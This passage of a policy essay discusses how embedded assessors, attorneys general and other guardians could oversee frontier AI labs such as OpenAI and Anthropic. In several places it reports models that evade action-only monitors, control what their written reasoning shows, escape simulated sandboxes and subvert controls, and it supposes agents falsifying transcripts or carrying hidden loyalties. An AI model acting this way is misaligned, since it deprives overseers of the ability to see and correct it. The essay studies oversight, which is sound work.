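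METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers had to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the removals made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. In a race, that is a fair reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but Anthropic could still give an unredacted copy to a guardian legally bound to keep it secret.

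OpenAI announced its programme on November 16. The four organisations have different jobs:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls.
- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and may later test its monitors.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
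- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give it some protection from censorship. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

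Critics complained that this was not the access Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

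OpenAI's staff had noticed some of the warning signs weeks before the July attack. An assessor who could read their messages might well have come across the discussion, but one limited to a single training run and a list of approved contacts could easily have missed it.

Neither company's assessors can halt a model, and they depend on the company's permission for access. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Banks, by contrast, cannot dismiss their supervisors. A charter could partly solve this by giving the guardian the right to appoint assessors, so that managers could not end an investigation because they disliked its direction.

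### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October may have made employees less willing to do so. According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that the job was to talk to METR.

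Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent. AI companies need rules about sensitive information, because a leak could help hackers or rivals. But employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute about an outside evaluator may decide to say as little as possible to the next one. A list of approved contacts could reassure the people on it that they are free to talk, but it does not help a junior engineer who notices something wrong and isn't on it.

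SB 53 protects safety staff who warn California's attorney general about a catastrophic risk, but it may not protect those who tell an embedded assessor, who works for a private organisation. A charter could allow employees to tell assessors anything relevant to their work, and let the guardian review any dismissal that followed such a conversation.

### Whether guardians with equally capable AI could keep up

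By the automated stage, even an employee who is honest and willing to talk may not know what the AI systems are doing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did.

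These results are a problem for OpenAI's reforms since July, which rely heavily on monitoring written reasoning. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace this monitoring. An assessor who reads the same reasoning will miss much of what the company's monitors miss.

A guardian could use AI as well. METR's three investigators needed AI agents to get through the material on the Hugging Face attack, though they found the agents were often unreliable. Better agents could read every log, compare the logs with the company's statements and suggest questions for the next meeting.

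The guardian might not need to match the whole company, because finding one mistake can be easier than preventing every mistake. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

However, the guardian would need AI as good as the project's, and companies use their best models internally before releasing them. In its complaint, the California Attorney General's Office describes the models OpenAI is developing as "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. A guardian with a public model would therefore be weakest when the project had just made a breakthrough. Companies can choose to share their internal models. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to theirs for a pilot assessment, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to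 March 2026)*.

If the project supplies the guardian's AI, the guardian also has to trust that AI. A model with a hidden loyalty to the company could ignore important evidence, and even without one, it could miss the same problems the project misses. The guardian could check the model's answers with a rival's model, but the project would reasonably object to showing its secrets to a competitor. It would be safer for the guardian to run several companies' models on computers that it controls and that have no connection to those companies.

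A guardian with capable AI still could not analyse a Slack message that the company withholds, reliably reconstruct a transcript that an agent has falsified, or get a judge to rule within hours. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers share powerful capabilities with several independent parties. For a charter, that would mean giving the guardian each new internal model when the company's own researchers get it, along with enough chips to use it properly.

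### Combining a guardian that informs with one that acts

The people who know most about an AI laboratory can rarely stop it. A charter could address this by requiring embedded assessors to report serious breaches to a body that could halt the project. OpenAI's assessors could report to the SSC, for instance, and Anthropic's to the trustees. An attorney general could receive the same report and go to court if the first body did nothing.

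METR already works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models. But helping a regulator does not oblige METR to tell it about a breach, and METR's agreements with companies limit what it can pass on.

Every additional guardian is someone the project might win over. Assessors are particularly vulnerable to this because few people have the skills, and many of them know one another. METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each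 expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but few assessors could count on resisting such an offer. OpenAI's protocols for assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and the other companies would be wise to have them too.

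A government that can stop a project may also use that power for its own ends. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of state as well as company executives, because a president who controlled the best AI systems might not need the consent of soldiers and officials. The guardian that acts should therefore be able to stop the project but not take over its models.

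Guardians can make mistakes too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the June order apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The government had used no formal tests and set no threshold in advance. Because its relations with Anthropic were already bad, outsiders could not tell whether it was worried about safety or punishing a company it disliked. A report from an independent assessor would have either helped the government justify the order or made it harder to issue.

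Requiring several guardians to agree reduces mistakes but makes deadlock more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three guardians judge each case independently. Each recognises a real breach 80% of the time and wrongly finds a breach in 10% of innocent cases.

If all three guardians must agree, they stop only 51% of breaches (0.8³) but almost never stop an innocent project. If any one can act alone, they stop 99% of breaches but wrongly stop 27% of innocent projects. Requiring two of the three is a good compromise, which stops about 90% of breaches and wrongly stops about 3% of innocent projects.

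Those figures hold only if the guardians judge independently. If all three rely on the same METR report, they will usually be right or wrong together, so the second and third signatures add little.

A charter could also require more guardians to agree when a mistaken decision would do more harm. Any one guardian might be able to pause a training run for two weeks, but extending the pause would take two. A mistaken pause would be expensive, but the project could resume where it left off. The June order shows that a company can survive having its best models off the market for nearly three weeks. If a dangerous model got out while a guardian waited for everyone to agree, the harm might be impossible to undo.

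### Whether any legal guardian survives a decisive advantage

A pessimist could say that all these arrangements fail when they matter most, because a legal right is useful only if somebody can enforce it. On this view, no court, government or group of states can force the project to do anything in the decisive stage, so the project could ignore the attorney general's lawsuit and the treaty members' votes.

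Partners who held the keys to a shared model might keep some leverage for a while, but a project that had pulled far ahead could probably train another model without them. Its leaders might still obey the charter out of conscience or habit, as most officials obey most laws, but people wanted an outside guardian so that they would not have to depend on that.

AI systems that refuse to help break the charter could be the best remaining protection. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models not to assist a coup, whoever gives the order. A project could likewise train its models not to help executives break its charter. The models would provide some of the protection that soldiers and officials provide when they refuse an illegal order. Someone would have to verify the training before the decisive stage, because leaders with that much power could remove the safeguard and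 tell outsiders it was still there.

The usual reply to the pessimist is that a guardian could keep a project from getting a decisive advantage by acting while the project still needs chips, electricity and permission to operate. A land trust is similarly useful if it stops owners from felling trees, even though it cannot put the trees back afterward.

This reply is convincing only if the guardian knows how much time is left. A company is unlikely to announce that it has entered the automated stage, and it may not be sure itself. In November, nearly four months after the fact, METR published its view that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. If development keeps accelerating, a similar delay could take up most of the time a guardian has.

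Early enforcement is also hard to defend in public, because the harm is still hypothetical and the losses from stopping a popular, profitable product are obvious. Bonta sued OpenAI only after its agents had attacked another company. A charter could make an early decision easier by setting measurable triggers years in advance. When an assessor found that AI was doing, say, half of the project's research, larger training runs would stop automatically until the guardian approved them. The project would then have to argue for continuing, and it would have to wait if the guardian was slow to decide.

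OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it partly fits this approach, because it is supposed to apply while OpenAI still needs its suppliers and investors. But it applies only if a rival is likely to reach AGI first, so if OpenAI pulls ahead, guardians have to rely on the rest of its charter. If the rival is ahead, OpenAI's researchers and chips would increase the rival's lead and might bring it closer to a decisive advantage. Before enforcing the promise, a guardian would have to find out who could still stop the rival.
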